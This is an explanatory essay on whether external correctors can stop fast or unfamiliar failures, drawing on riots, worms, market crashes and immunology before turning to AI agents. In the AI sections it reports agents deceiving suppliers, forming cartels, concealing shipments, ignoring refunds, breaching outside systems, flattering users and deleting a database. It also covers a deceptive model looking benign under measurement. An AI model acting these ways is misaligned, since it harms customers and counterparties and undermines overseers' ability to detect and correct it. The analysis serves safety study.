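Riots rise and fall within days, so they look more like burn-out than most crime does. In October 2005 two teenagers died in an electricity substation near Paris while hiding from police, and rioting spread across France for about three weeks. Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues reproduced its course with a model adapted from epidemiology, in which each area has a limited pool of people who might join. Rioting nearby draws them in, and rioters drop out at a steady rate and don't return. The unrest in the model fades without a separate term for police.

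The timing gives this some support. Car burnings peaked on the night of 6 November, two days before the government declared a state of emergency, so the emergency didn't start the decline. But thousands of police were on the streets throughout and made nearly 3,000 arrests. A steady drop-out rate could result from boredom, fear of arrest or arrest itself, and a good fit to the curve isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

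Toby Davies and colleagues included police in a model of the London riots of August 2011. Their simulated rioters choose where to go based on distance, the shops there and the number of rioters relative to police, who can arrest them. In the simulations, more officers or a faster response reduced the disorder. The model assumes that police deter rioters, so this result helps to estimate how much policing a riot might require but doesn't test whether policing works.

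The 2011 riots in England offer a rough test of whether police end riots. London had about 6,000 officers on duty on Monday 8 August, when the rioting peaked, and about 16,000 the next night, when the city was mostly quiet. Manchester and Birmingham, which had no reinforcement on that scale, had serious rioting that Tuesday. This suggests that the extra police helped end the London riots. But London had already had three nights of disorder, and many of its shops closed early on Tuesday, so fatigue and early closing may account for part of the calm.

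## When do external correctors fail to keep up?

An external corrector can be strong enough to stop a process and still fail because it acts too late. The harm from a delay depends mainly on how fast the process grows, and some processes finish before anyone has understood the first warning. Correctors also do worse against unfamiliar threats, and sometimes the response does more damage than the threat.

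### The arithmetic of delay

The *response lag*, written τ, is the time between the start of a process and effective action against it. If the process doubles every T, then during the lag it grows by a factor of

2^(τ/T)

Suppose a fire doubles in size every minute. It will be 32 times its original size if the crew takes five minutes to arrive, and 1,024 times if the crew takes ten. Sending twice as many firefighters makes up for only one minute of delay.

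Delay can also make a corrector push too hard or relax too soon. In the earlier model of a corrected process, each cell's risk of removal depended on the number of cells at that moment. If it depends on the number of cells one lag ago, the equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(t) × [1 − N(t − τ)/K]

N(t) is the current size, N(t − τ) is the size one lag earlier, and K is the level at which a corrector without delay would hold the process. The ecologist Hutchinson proposed this *delayed logistic equation* in 1948. Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, explains that its behaviour depends on rτ, the growth rate multiplied by the lag. The third column below applies the thresholds to the earlier example, where r was 0.5 a day and K was 1,000 cells.

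| rτ | Lag in doubling times | Lag in the example | What the process does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/e (0.37) | Under 0.53 | Under 18 hours | Levels off smoothly at K |
| 1/e to π/2 (1.57) | 0.53 to 2.27 | 18 hours to 3.1 days | Overshoots K, then settles |
| Above π/2 | Over 2.27 | Over 3.1 days | Keeps swinging above and below K |

With a short lag, the corrector responds to a size close to the current one, and the process slows before passing K. With a longer lag, the process passes K while the corrector is still responding to a smaller size. The correction then continues for too long and pushes the process below K, but each swing is smaller than the last. Beyond π/2, the swings no longer die away. The correction is strongest when the process is already falling and weakest when it is growing back.

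Both thresholds come from the equation for small departures from K. If X is the distance from K, then approximately dX/dt = −rX(t − τ). If X returns smoothly to zero, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−μt) for some rate μ, which requires μτ × e^(−μτ) = rτ. The left side is at most 1/e, so a smooth return is impossible when rτ is greater than 1/e. If X swings by a constant amount, it follows a cosine wave, cos(νt). The slope of this wave is −ν times its value a quarter of a cycle earlier, so the equation holds only if ν = r and the lag is a quarter of a cycle. That gives rτ = π/2 and a cycle four lags long.

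An overshooting process stops growing one lag after it reaches K, when the corrector responds to that size. During the lag it grows more slowly than it would without correction, so its first peak is below K × 2^(τ/T). With a two-day lag in the example, the peak would be under about 2,700 cells.

The mathematician Wright conjectured in 1955 that the process settles from any starting size if rτ is at most π/2, and *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) confirmed it. But the thresholds are specific to this equation. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) adds delay to logistic growth in a different way, and there the delay never causes lasting swings but can drive the population extinct.

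Delay affects self-limiting processes too. In the 1950s the entomologist Nicholson kept blowflies on a fixed food supply for nearly two years, and their numbers rose and fell every 35 to 40 days. Hutchinson's equation reproduces such a cycle with a lag of about nine days, but the larvae took about 15 days to mature, so the thresholds are a rough guide. A corrector that responds within half a doubling time can probably keep a process steady. One that takes several doubling times, as weasels may when voles are breeding fast, risks large swings.

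Ruan also describes a process with two brakes, one immediate and one delayed. If the immediate brake is at least as strong as the delayed one, the process settles no matter how long the delay is. An immediate brake can therefore make up for the other's delay, even if it is too weak to hold the process at a low level by itself.

### A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds

A computer *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated its growth from the traffic it sent to networks they monitored. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 (±1) seconds. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

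People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This relieved the networks but didn't limit the infection, because the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine before anyone began filtering. Doubling every 8.5 seconds, a worm can grow from one machine to 65,000 in under two and a half minutes. Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so it grew only about threefold during an hour's delay early in its spread.

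Slammer also slowed itself. It fitted into a single packet of data and did not wait for a reply, so each infected machine sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. After about three minutes, the copies were competing for bandwidth and the worm's growth slowed. This form of exhaustion came too late to protect most vulnerable machines, and the network congestion was itself the main harm. Slammer carried no instructions to destroy anything, but the congestion led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of service. The worm also disabled data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003).

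Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how quickly two kinds of defence would have to act to contain a worm like Code Red. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours. Blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if each block took effect within 20 minutes of infection. A defence that blocked any message containing the worm's code had up to two hours to take effect, because a single captured copy was enough to block all the rest.

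Faster worms leave much less time to respond. Against a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second, even the code filter had to act within two minutes. In the model, a worm's growth rate is its probe rate multiplied by the share of internet addresses that are vulnerable. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, the number of machines infected by that worm would double about every 8.3 seconds, close to Slammer's pace.

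These limits assume that the defence covers the whole internet. In another simulation, only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, which left 0.3% of the routes between vulnerable machines open. A worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of the machines, however quickly the filters started. The code filter also relies on every copy of the worm looking alike. Against a worm that rewrote itself each time it spread, the filter could do no better than blocking infected machines one by one.

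### Five seconds and 45 minutes

Two failures in American financial markets show the difference between stopping a process automatically and looking for its cause first. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' joint report on what followed.

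The fund's selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded more. Traders who buy and resell within the day normally absorb bursts of selling, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At that moment the exchange's computers stopped trading for five seconds. This safeguard starts when a chain of automatic sell orders threatens to move the price too far at once. During the pause people can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new starting price. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that the index contract fell 12.75 points in about half a second before the pause and rose more than 40 points in the three minutes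 after it.

The pause may have caused the recovery, but it didn't remove the source of the selling. The fund's program kept selling into a rising market until 2:51 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Low prices might have brought buyers back even without the pause. Duffy also chaired the company that owned the exchange, so he had an interest in crediting its safeguard.

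The best evidence that the pause worked is that some individual shares kept falling after the index contract had started to recover. The comparison is rough, because individual shares have fewer buyers than the index contract. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of these shares, but Duffy believed that orders then moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. As with the worm filters, a corrector that covered only some routes was of limited use. In June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule to close this gap. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange would have to stop trading it for five minutes.

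The brokerage firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop on the system that failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight order-sending servers. When trading began, a setting in the new orders switched on an old program still on that server. A 2005 change had stopped the old program from counting completed trades, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

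Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The trading continued while they looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old program on those servers too.

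The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion more. If these trades had passed through the account at a steady pace, they would have exceeded the limit in about one second. An automatic stop at that point could have worked without anyone knowing which server was at fault.

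Knight's losses grew steadily because its error, unlike Slammer, did not copy itself. But they averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a steady process can be too fast for people to stop in time. Of these cases, Knight's is the most like the AI agent that deletes files for no consistent reason, because engineers had to stop software whose behaviour they did not understand.

### Meeting a threat for the first time

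A corrector may also be slow because the threat is new to it. When a virus enters the body for the first time, very few T cells and B cells can recognise it. Those few have to multiply for days before they can clear the infection, and antibodies usually take a week or more to appear in useful amounts. Some of the cells survive as memory cells, so if the same virus returns, the body starts with more cells that recognise it, and they respond within a few days.

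Suppose a virus doubles every 12 hours, and the adaptive immune system responds five days sooner to a virus it has encountered before than to a new one. Five days is ten doublings, so there would be about 1,000 times as much virus when the slower response began. In a real infection the gap would be smaller, partly because the innate immune system begins to slow most viruses within hours, even if they are new to the body.

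The same inexperience can affect a whole population. In 1846 measles reached the Faroe Islands for the first time since 1781, and about 6,000 of the 7,800 islanders fell ill within months. The Danish doctor Peter Panum found that none of the many old people who had caught measles in the 1781 outbreak caught it again. Most younger islanders had no such protection, yet fewer than one in thirty of those who fell ill died.

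Measles reached Fiji in 1875 and killed perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the population. Few Faroese and almost no Fijians had immune memory of measles, so a lack of memory can't explain why the death toll was so much higher in Fiji. Accounts from Fiji describe whole villages falling ill at once, with nobody well enough to fetch water, prepare food or nurse the sick, and many people died of dysentery or exposure. Inherited differences in resistance may have contributed too, but they are hard to separate from the effects of hunger and poor care.

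The historian David Jones made a similar argument about the Americas in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003). He objected to explaining Native American deaths mainly by a lack of immunity, when many people also suffered war, displacement and hunger. A lack of immunity explains why a new disease can quickly infect nearly everyone, but the number who die also depends on people's living conditions and whether anyone can care for them.

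### Overwhelmed, disabled and harmful correctors

Most correctors can do only so much work in a day. Suppose again that cells grow at a rate of 0.5 a day, and that the immune system can remove at most 200 a day. A group of 300 cells adds about 150 a day, so the immune system can shrink it. A group of 600 adds about 300 a day, so it keeps growing. The limit is 400 cells, where growth equals the maximum rate of removal. A corrector that waits for a single doubling, from 300 to 600, can therefore lose the ability to stop the growth.

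Overload can also delay or distort the information a corrector depends on. The SEC found that Knight's main risk-monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, and that its reports on the morning of the failure were inaccurate. Staff who were already struggling to find the fault therefore had only a poor idea of how large the problem had become.

HIV gradually disables its external corrector, the immune system. The virus infects CD4 T cells, most easily when they are active, so an immune response to HIV gives it more cells to infect. The immune system usually brings the virus down from its early peak, and an infected person may then feel well for years. During that time, an observer might think the immune system had the virus under control. But without treatment the number of CD4 cells keeps falling, until the body can no longer control infections that rarely harm healthy people. HIV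 also changes its appearance to avoid recognition, as tumours can, but the loss of CD4 cells weakens the response to other diseases as well.

In severe COVID-19, an excessive immune response can injure the lungs. In 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial tested dexamethasone, a drug that suppresses inflammation and immune activity. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those assigned dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who received usual care. Among patients who did not need oxygen, the figures were 17.8% and 14.0%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The drug acts as a partial removal test because it weakens the immune response. It saved lives among the sickest patients, but there was no sign that it helped people with milder illness, who may still have needed that response to control the virus.

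### When correctors have kept up

Correctors have succeeded when they detected a problem early, had the authority to act, had spare capacity and could respond before knowing the cause. All four conditions held in Hanoi in 2003, when a traveller brought in SARS, a severe lung disease new to doctors. Within days of his admission, the hospital called in Carlo Urbani of the World Health Organization (WHO), who recognised that something unusual was spreading among the staff and urged them to isolate patients.

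In early March Urbani and his colleagues persuaded Vietnam's health ministry to take emergency measures, including isolating patients and closing the affected hospital to new ones. Another hospital in the city had room to isolate SARS patients. The measures could begin before laboratories had identified the virus, because isolation can stop an infection that spreads between people whatever its cause. Urbani caught SARS and died later that month. Vietnam had 63 cases and five deaths, and at the end of April it became the first country WHO declared to have contained the disease.

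SARS was also easier to contain because people with it rarely infected others before they had symptoms, so doctors could find most of them in time. COVID-19 often spreads before symptoms appear, so isolating only people who were visibly ill could not contain it.

A response that needs no diagnosis usually stops harmless activity as well as harmful activity, so people must be willing to use it on suspicion. A five-second pause in trading disrupts little. Blocking Slammer also caused little disruption, because the worm used a channel that few essential services needed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* warns that if it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Disconnecting Knight's faulty system would have interrupted the firm's business but stopped the losses before anyone had found the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's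 technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

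## How much of the reassurance about incoherent AI rests on external correctors?

Most of the reassurance about incoherent AI seems to rest on external correctors. Research on incoherent AI has measured how much a model's errors vary between attempts, which is different from measuring whether the resulting harm stops. When researchers left AI agents to run simulated businesses with nobody to intervene, a few failures faded, but others lasted until the agent ran out of money or the experiment ended.

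### From a survey to a measurement

Sohl-Dickstein tested his idea in 2023 with the help of 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains what something does. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent.

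He called this a pilot experiment, and the people who ranked coherence disagreed widely. He also noted that clever entities may look incoherent only because observers can't follow their plans. More important for safety, he cautioned that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability triples while the share halves, the entity becomes 1.5 times as effective, so a less coherent AI could still do more damage.

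Hägele and colleagues replaced these opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual results around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the tasks:

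error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

Incoherence is zero if a model makes the same mistake every time, and one if its results are right on average but scatter around the correct answer.

Suppose a model writes a program that has to pass one automatic test, and 7 out of 10 attempts pass. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is 0.7. The squared bias is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The total error is 0.30, so error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%.

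Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave. Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Difficulty could explain part of this, because models reason for longer about hard questions. So Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

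The findings on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions they were as incoherent as smaller models' errors or slightly more so. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

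These results led Hägele and colleagues to compare future AI failures to industrial accidents. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, for example by rewarding the wrong behaviour. A model could pursue such a goal quite consistently.

### A dispute about a ratio

The paper drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a high value doesn't show that a model is weak or harmless. He imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. More than 99.9% of its error would count as incoherent, but the model would rarely make errors and could be extremely capable.

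For example, if a model passes a single software test with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p) and its error is 1 − p, so its error-incoherence, the ratio of the two, is p. A more reliable model therefore scores as more incoherent on this test. A model that always fails scores 0, while one that passes 99 times out of 100 scores 0.99.

One of the researchers conceded part of this in a reply to RobertM. The researcher agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for AI far more capable than people. The team then revised its blog post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

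In a later reply, the team defended the paper's main conclusion by arguing that a model's copies are less likely to work towards the same harmful end if its unintended goals differ from one run to the next. They also argued that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would keep producing an outcome that people don't want. This is true only if researchers test it in situations where it would act on its hidden aims. As RobertM pointed out, such a system could look friendly while anyone was measuring it, and its few errors could be scattered.

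Another commenter gave a better reason to take the results seriously. Some researchers fear that AI will become good at achieving goals before it acquires the right ones. A capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would usually choose the same best action for that goal. Inconsistent failures are therefore evidence against this danger, though the commenter considered that evidence extremely weak.

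RobertM accepted that error-incoherence rises with the length of a task. But this finding doesn't support the argument from burn-out, because the experiments didn't measure whether harm stops. Each attempt ended when the model gave its answer or submitted its code, and nothing kept running afterwards.

Suppose one faulty agent always deletes a company's payroll folder, and another deletes a different folder each time. The first agent's error-incoherence is zero, and the second's is close to one. Each may delete only one folder per failure, but these ratios would be the same if both agents went on to delete the rest.

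### When random errors cancel out

Incoherence can limit harm if later errors undo earlier ones. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 entries in a warehouse's stock records, each wrong by one item. If every error is in the same direction, the count is wrong by 10,000. If each entry is equally likely to be too high or too low, most of the errors cancel, and the count is typically wrong by about √10,000, or 100.

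That is a hundredfold reduction without a corrector, but the error keeps growing with the square root of the number of entries. Stopping the growth requires something that pulls the count back towards the truth. If a check removed a tenth of the accumulated error before each new entry, the typical error would level off at about 2.3 items, however long the AI ran. Hägele and colleagues also write that, in AI agents in general, variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless an active mechanism corrects it.

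Errors also cancel only if some of them undo others. An agent that deletes 10,000 files at random leaves all 10,000 missing, because deleting one file doesn't restore another.

### What ends an incoherent failure today

Several things can end an incoherent failure, and they differ in whether they would still be there if the same agent ran somewhere else.

| What limits or ends the failure | Kind | Main weakness |
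|---|---|---|
| Later errors undo earlier ones | Self-limitation | Many actions have no opposite |
| The agent loses track of what it was doing | Self-limitation | Its next activity may also be harmful |
| The agent stops using its tools correctly | Self-limitation | Earlier damage remains |
| The agent notices and corrects its own mistake | Self-limitation | A confused agent may check badly too |
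| Money or files run out | Self-limitation (exhaustion) | The loss depends on what the agent can reach |
| A user interrupts | External corrector | Somebody has to be watching |
| Automatic tests reject the work | External corrector | Tests cover only the faults somebody foresaw |
| A spending cap or time limit takes effect | External corrector | It limits only what it counts |
| Someone restores a backup | External corrector | Payments and sent emails can't be restored |
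| The developer withdraws the model | External corrector | Some users have usually suffered harm already |

Backups reverse damage after the agent has stopped, which no form of self-limitation in the table does reliably. Of these correctors, only withdrawal protects every user at once.

The kind of failure probably determines which of these matters most. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that error-incoherence lumps together failures that have different causes and need different fixes. An agent that has lost track of its task may wander into something harmless, whereas one stuck in a loop may repeat the same damage indefinitely.

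Incoherent errors are often easier to correct than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Bias did not change, because averaging can't remove a mistake that every answer shares. But someone has to collect and combine the answers before acting on them. The researchers point out that this is rarely practical for an agent acting in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts.

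### Agents left to run a business

A removal test for AI agents would leave them running with nobody to intervene. Backlund and Petersson (2025) came close to this in *Vending-Bench*. They gave each AI agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it a daily fee of $2. Each agent had to order goods from suppliers by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

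Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But every model had runs that broke down. Typically, an agent assumed an order had arrived before it had, failed to find the goods, and tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. A person could have waited a few hours and looked again.

Some of these failures were temporary. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash announced early on that its business had failed, and it stopped doing anything useful. More than 800 messages later, it worked out from the date of an email that its goods had arrived after its last attempt to stock the machine, and it began selling again. Backlund and Petersson found that agents rarely recovered in this way.

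Other failures persisted. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent forgot how to call its tools and spent the last 1,300 or so messages only describing what it meant to do. This failure was self-limiting in one sense, because an agent without tools can do no further harm. But simulated time advanced only when an agent used a tool, whereas a real business would have kept paying rent while its manager did nothing.

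At least one failure escalated after an agent using Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The agent emailed the supplier every day with threats of legal action, and shortened the deadline it gave from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order that had cost $272.50. It was still making threats when the daily fee used up its money.

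This was not a clean removal test, because the software told an agent to continue whenever it stopped using its tools. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent had declared its business closed and written that it would do nothing more, so its failure might have ended sooner without these reminders. On the other hand, the agents could do little more than lose a few hundred dollars and send emails that no real person would read.

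Newer models break down much less on this kind of task. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers and other disruptions, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol turned its $500 into an average of $14,428 over six runs in September 2026. AI agents still struggle with other long tasks. In *MerchantBench*, which simulates running an online shop for a year, the best agent ended with only 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

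As breakdowns became rarer, Andon Labs began to find misconduct that served the agent's goal of making money. In the September runs, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices when bargaining with suppliers. Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments and wrote this down as its policy. Following a written policy, even a dishonest one, is not incoherent in any ordinary sense.

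An experiment with Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026 tested what happens when overseers don't act on the reports they receive. Several agents competed for customers and could report problems to their management, but every report received the same automatic reply. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while a competing model paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty.

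Some of the agents may have behaved badly because they knew nobody could get hurt. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also considered skipping a payment to customers because they were only "part of the simulation". Opus 4.8 deceived suppliers less but was easier to cheat. In one run it paid a supplier more than $9,000 for an overpriced membership, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*.

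Two real businesses run by AI stopped losing money for different reasons. Futurism describes an AI that started with $1,000 to run a kiosk in a newspaper's offices. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and its losses ended only because it ran out of money. In Stockholm, a café run by Google's Gemini lost money for months, and at one point the AI agreed to give a customer a 99% discount. Petersson (2026) recounts in the talk *Vending-Bench* that the owners stepped in and replaced Gemini with another model.

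These experiments are small, with five or six runs for most models, and can't establish how often failures fade in ordinary use. But they show that an incoherent failure can last as long as the experiment allows. They also weaken the assumption that unsupervised failures will be incoherent.

### What happens when correctors miss a failure

Suppose people run AI agents a million times a day, and one run in 10,000 starts something destructive. That makes 100 destructive failures a day. One a day gets through if correctors catch 99% of them in time, and ten get through if they catch 90%.

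Self-limitation can be added to the same calculation. If half of the failures fade by themselves before doing any harm, the number that get through each day is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.5

The figure would be 1 without self-limitation and 50 without correctors. To match these correctors, self-limitation would have to end 99% of failures harmlessly. Nobody has measured the true share, but recoveries were rare in the 2025 Vending-Bench runs, which suggests that it was far lower for those agents.

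The true catch rate is also hard to know, because undetected failures go uncounted. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for tests in which its models had broken into outside computer systems, and found three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later found a fourth, from January, in records that the search had missed.

The example so far assumes that each failure does its damage once and ends. The table shows what changes if harms persist or spread.

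| Share caught | Get through each day | Active at once if each lasts 30 days | Daily total if each sets off five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 30 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 10 | 300 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 600 | Keeps rising |

In the last column, every failure that gets through starts five new ones, and correctors catch the same share of those. At a 90% catch rate, an average of 0.5 of every five new failures get through, so ten failures lead to five more, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. At 80%, an average of one in five gets through, so each failure replaces itself and the chain never shrinks. This is the same threshold as a reproduction number of one in an epidemic. When harms spread this way, a small fall in the catch rate can turn a limited problem into a runaway process.

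Many copies of a model may also share a fault. Suppose a flawed update causes no failures for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. The average is still 100 a day, but correctors that can handle only 1,000 a day would miss at least 9,000 failures, an average of at least 90 a day instead of one.

Incoherence could help here, because copies that fail in varied ways are less likely to fail together. This is probably the best reason to find incoherent failures less frightening than consistent ones. But varied failures are also harder to recognise, just as a computer worm is harder to recognise if it rewrites itself each time it spreads.

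People may also check less carefully as failures become rarer, much as American banks held less cash once they had a central bank to borrow from. Suppose better models reduce destructive failures from one run in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and reviewers relax until they catch 90% instead of 99%. At a million runs a day, one failure a day still gets through, so improving the models has not improved safety.

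### Resilience and disempowerment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make perhaps the strongest case that external correctors will cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish how fast laboratories improve AI from how fast organisations adopt it. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system would have to work reliably in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, so unreliable systems should fail early, while the stakes are low.

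They also want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because nobody can foresee every danger. Resilience comes partly from having many separate defences. A fraudulent email written by an AI may have to get past a mail filter, a suspicious employee and a bank's checks. If each misses one attempt in ten, and their mistakes are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

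This argument relies on external correctors, such as buyers who reject unreliable systems and defences that contain the damage, and only a little on burn-out. So even a strong case for optimism about AI accidents depends on people and institutions continuing to make these corrections.

Slow adoption is the less certain part of the argument. Petersson says that AI-run vending machines at his company, Andon Labs, were struggling about a year to a year and a half before he spoke, and that by the time he spoke an AI was managing a café and had hired its human staff. Andon Labs exists to try such things, so its pace is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or power companies will adopt AI. But its experience suggests that technical difficulty may not delay adoption for long once an organisation is willing to accept the risk.

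Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human control could weaken even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI takes over more of this work, institutions could keep running, and even grow richer, while people lose the means to change what those institutions do. Losses in one area could also lead to losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers might use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect workers.

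This argument does not require AI to be coherent. Each system might do roughly what its owner wants and occasionally fail erratically, while the people who used to catch such failures gradually lose their influence.

The argument is a forecast, and institutions don't always neglect people whose work they don't need. Many governments pay pensions to citizens who will never work again. But pensions don't show how a state would treat a population whose work it hardly needed, because pensioners can vote and most have younger relatives who work and pay taxes.

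Narayanan and Kapoor have better historical evidence, since they can point to how earlier technologies spread. But history is less informative about whether organisations will keep their correctors once they depend on AI. If a company's staff can still run its warehouse by hand, it can switch off a faulty AI and work less efficiently for a day. Once those staff have left, switching off the AI also stops deliveries. The switch still works, but managers have a stronger reason to leave a system running when they suspect a fault.

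## Can today's correctors keep up with fast and unfamiliar AI failures?

Some developers can now halt an AI system within a minute of deciding to. In well-documented failures from 2025 and 2026, most of the delay came before that decision, because nobody had noticed the problem or the people responsible had not acted. Correctors also struggled with faults that no one had thought to test for, although they could sometimes respond effectively without a diagnosis, for example by restoring an earlier version.

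### Seven failures compared

In this table, a fault is "consistent" if the system kept failing in the same direction or in pursuit of the same end.

| Failure | Harm began | Who noticed | First action | Ended | Could not be undone | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24–25 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI staff, by 27 April | 27 April | About 29 April | Decisions made on its advice | Consistent |
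| Grok posts antisemitic messages | 7–8 July 2025 | Users of X | 8 July | 16 hours after a faulty update | Posts already read and copied | Consistent |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | About 18 July 2025 | The user | The user tried a rollback | When the rollback worked | The user's lost time | Probably incoherent |
| Grok makes sexualised images of real people | Late December 2025 | Victims, journalists, regulators | 9 January 2026 | Partly, from 14 January | Copies of the images | Consistent |
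| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April 2026 | Anthropic, in July | 23 July | By the end of each test run | Exposure of private data | Mixed |
| OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI on 19 July | By 13 July | About 13 July | Copying of private code | Consistent |
| An OpenAI research model gets online | 20 September 2026 | A monitoring system, within 15 minutes | 3 minutes after the alert | About 2.5 hours later | A message to an outside chatbot | Consistent |

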